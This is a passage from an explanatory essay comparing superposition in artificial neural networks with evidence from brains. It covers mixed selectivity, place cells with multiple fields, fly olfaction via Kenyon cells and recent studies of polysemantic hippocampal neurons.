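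Nonlinear mixing is also less common than this theory might suggest. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only a limited amount in both areas it compared. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) found even less in the largest test in people's medial temporal lobes, *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*. They recorded 3,109 neurons while 16 patients compared pictures. Each trial began with a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?", followed by two of four pictures.

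The picture affected the firing of 597 neurons, and the question affected 200. Both affected 73 neurons, more than the 38 or so we would expect if the two effects were independent, but most of the affected neurons responded to only one of the two. Only 50 neurons responded to particular combinations of picture and question. Bausch and colleagues suggest that keeping the two mostly separate makes it easier to generalise, because a pattern that means "biscuit" stays the same whatever the question. Each session used only four pictures, so the experiment can't show how many different objects a neuron responds to.

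### When mixing makes stimuli harder to recover

Mixing helps a readout that needs combinations, but it can harm one that needs the separate parts. Orhan and Ma showed this in a 2015 theoretical study of neurons whose response to two objects combines their responses to each object alone, as experiments often find in the visual cortex.

For a simple version, let x and y be properties of two objects, such as their brightness, and suppose that two neurons have the activities

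r₁ = 0.6x + 0.4y
r₂ = 0.4x + 0.6y.

Without noise, 3r₁ − 2r₂ equals x exactly. Real neurons are noisy, and this calculation amplifies their noise. If the two neurons have independent noise of equal variance, the variance of the estimate is 3² + 2² = 13 times that of a neuron that responds to x alone. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it would be only about 1.3 times that neuron's variance. With equal weights, no readout could separate x from y.

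Orhan and Ma found that mixing usually does more harm than even a large increase in the neurons' noise, and that the harm grows with the number of objects. But mixing can be harmless. If the weights are (0.71, 0.71) for one neuron and (−0.71, 0.71) for the other, both neurons mix the objects completely, but the directions for x and y are perpendicular, as in the rotated pair of French and dog, and the noise doesn't grow.

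Rigotti and colleagues asked how many rules a readout could learn, while Orhan and Ma asked how precisely it could recover each object when several are present. Their question is closer to the problem of interference, but their objects are all present all the time, whereas sparse features are rarely active together.

### Place cells with several fields

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place, called the cell's place field. A cell often has only one field in the small enclosures used in most experiments, but many cells have several in larger spaces.

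Rich and colleagues (2014) recorded from rats on a track 48 metres long. Each cell's fields appeared at random positions along the track, but cells differed greatly in how readily they formed fields, so some had many and many had few or none. As a result, the number of cells with at least one field grew only logarithmically with the length of the track. Eliav and colleagues (2021) flew bats through a tunnel 200 metres long. Individual cells had several fields, which ranged from 0.6 to 32 metres in length, and two fields of the same cell could differ in size by a factor of 20.

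The activity of a group of cells can show where the animal is even when each cell has several fields and so can't identify the position alone. Suppose that each cell has five fields, each five metres long, at random places in the 200-metre tunnel. Each cell is then active in an eighth of the tunnel, so each additional active cell rules out about seven eighths of the remaining wrong positions. Eliav and colleagues calculated that the mixed-size code they found locates the animal much more precisely in a large space than codes with a single field size.

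Positions can share place cells unusually easily because an animal is in only one place at a time, so two positions can never be active together and interfere. The two-word phrases that Gurnee and colleagues studied in language models could also share neurons easily, for the same reason: two of them could never be active together.

In these experiments, cells took on more fields as there was more space to cover, but on the rats' track, many cells had no fields while others had several. Random placement explains this pattern without any shortage of neurons, much as random starting weights made features collide in Lecomte and colleagues' networks. If the hippocampus were short of neurons for that track, we would expect it to use the cells without fields first. Scarcity may still matter over a lifetime, because a rat has to remember many places and the cells without fields on one track may have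 them elsewhere, but neither experiment tested this.

Findings about how neurons represent places may not apply to how they represent people and objects. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* notes that concept cells are tuned to their subjects before a person learns a new story, whereas rodent place cells can acquire their place fields while the animal explores.

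### Few receptors, many smells

A fruit fly has about 50 types of smell receptor and humans have about 400, but both can encounter many thousands of airborne chemicals. Most receptor types respond to many chemicals, and most chemicals activate several types, so the brain has to identify a smell from the pattern of activity across types. The bottleneck is the number of receptor types, each of which needs its own gene. Neurons are comparatively plentiful, since many carry the same type of receptor.

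In the terms used earlier, the receptor types are the m measurements and the concentrations of all possible chemicals are the F features, nearly all of them zero. Compressed sensing solves this problem. By the formula 2k ln(F/k), 50 receptor types would be just enough to identify three chemicals out of 10,000. This figure is idealised, because real receptors are noisy and saturate, and one chemical can block another.

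The signals then pass to about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells. Each receives input from only about six types, in combinations that look close to random, and there are about 16 million ways to choose six types out of 50. A Kenyon cell fires only if several of its inputs are active together, and an inhibitory neuron suppresses all but the most strongly driven cells, so each smell activates a small share of them. As a result, two smells with similar receptor patterns activate sets of Kenyon cells that are more distinct than those patterns. When a smell comes with food, the fly learns mainly by weakening the connections from that smell's Kenyon cells to output neurons that promote avoidance, without first working out which chemicals the smell contains. Other smells activate mostly different Kenyon cells, so the fly's response to them changes little.

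This arrangement resembles Hänni and colleagues' layer of random subsets, which also relies on random connections and a threshold. But there are 40 times as many Kenyon cells as receptor types, so the system has an expansion as well as a bottleneck. In the bottleneck, smells share neurons because neurons are scarce. In the expansion, Kenyon cells combine receptor types because combinations make smells easier to separate, as in the prefrontal example.

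### Testing superposition in recordings

Researchers have recently begun to look for superposition in brains under that name. In the most direct attempt, *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, Yan, Hayden and their colleagues (2026) recorded 498 hippocampal neurons in 15 patients who were listening to 47 minutes of podcasts, or 7,346 words. They represented each noun by 100 numbers taken from GPT-2 and fitted a model that predicts each neuron's firing from these numbers. They then used the model to predict how each neuron would respond to 50,000 nouns.

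The predicted responses had several separate peaks, at nouns with unrelated meanings. The researchers also split the population's activity into 13 modules, each a different weighting of the neurons. The highest-scoring words were more alike than random words in one module, about as varied in eight, and more varied in four. Simulated concept cells, built from the estimates of Waydo and colleagues, responded to far fewer words than the recorded neurons did.

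This is good evidence that these neurons are not dedicated to single concepts during natural speech. The greater-than-random variety is especially interesting because unrelated concepts rarely come up together, so they can share a neuron with little interference. But the evidence for superposition is much weaker. The model describes every neuron's tuning with 100 numbers, so it could not reveal more than 100 independent features, far fewer than the neurons recorded. Ordinary features in rotated directions would also produce neurons that respond to unrelated words. And most of the 50,000 responses are predictions about words the patients never heard.

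Yan and Hayden don't think their results rule out concept cells. They suggest that isolated pictures favour dedicated neurons, while rapid speech with thousands of passing concepts favours shared ones. To settle this, researchers would have to test the same neurons with both pictures and speech.

Several other studies apply interpretability tools to brain data without testing whether brains use superposition. Lepori and colleagues (2026) predicted brain scans from the latents of sparse autoencoders, and Zeng and Gallant (2025), in *Disentangling Superpositions*, did something similar with sparse concepts. Both methods undo superposition in a language model. Each point in a brain scan also averages over many neurons, so it can't show what any one of them responds to. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) fits sparse autoencoders to a transformer trained on neural recordings, so its results also describe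 the transformer more directly than the brain.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) assumes that neural systems use superposition, but lists as an open question whether sparse overlapping features describe real brain activity well. It also mentions some evidence against the assumption. Tuning is strikingly similar across individuals and species, from cells early in the visual system to cells that respond to faces. This suggests that some prominent features have dedicated neurons, which would fit the toy models, where common and important features each have their own dimension.

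Brains and artificial networks are most alike in how information can be read out of them. According to *Invariant visual object recognition*, neurons in the temporal visual cortex each respond to a small proportion of objects, and a dot product with the firing rates of a group of neurons is enough to identify the object. The information grows almost in proportion to the number of neurons, up to about 20 neurons. Both systems can therefore be fairly described as allowing a linear readout from a sparse, distributed code.

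Brains resemble neural networks least in why they share neurons among concepts. Only the smell receptors show a clear shortage, and it is a shortage of receptor types rather than neurons. Association, flexible computation and chance could plausibly explain the sharing in concept cells, prefrontal neurons and place cells. Nobody has compared the number of features in any brain region with its number of neurons, and recording a few hundred neurons out of a billion isn't enough to count the features. The comparison might be possible for the fly's 2,000 Kenyon cells, because a chemist can prepare more than 2,000 distinct smells and know exactly what is in each.
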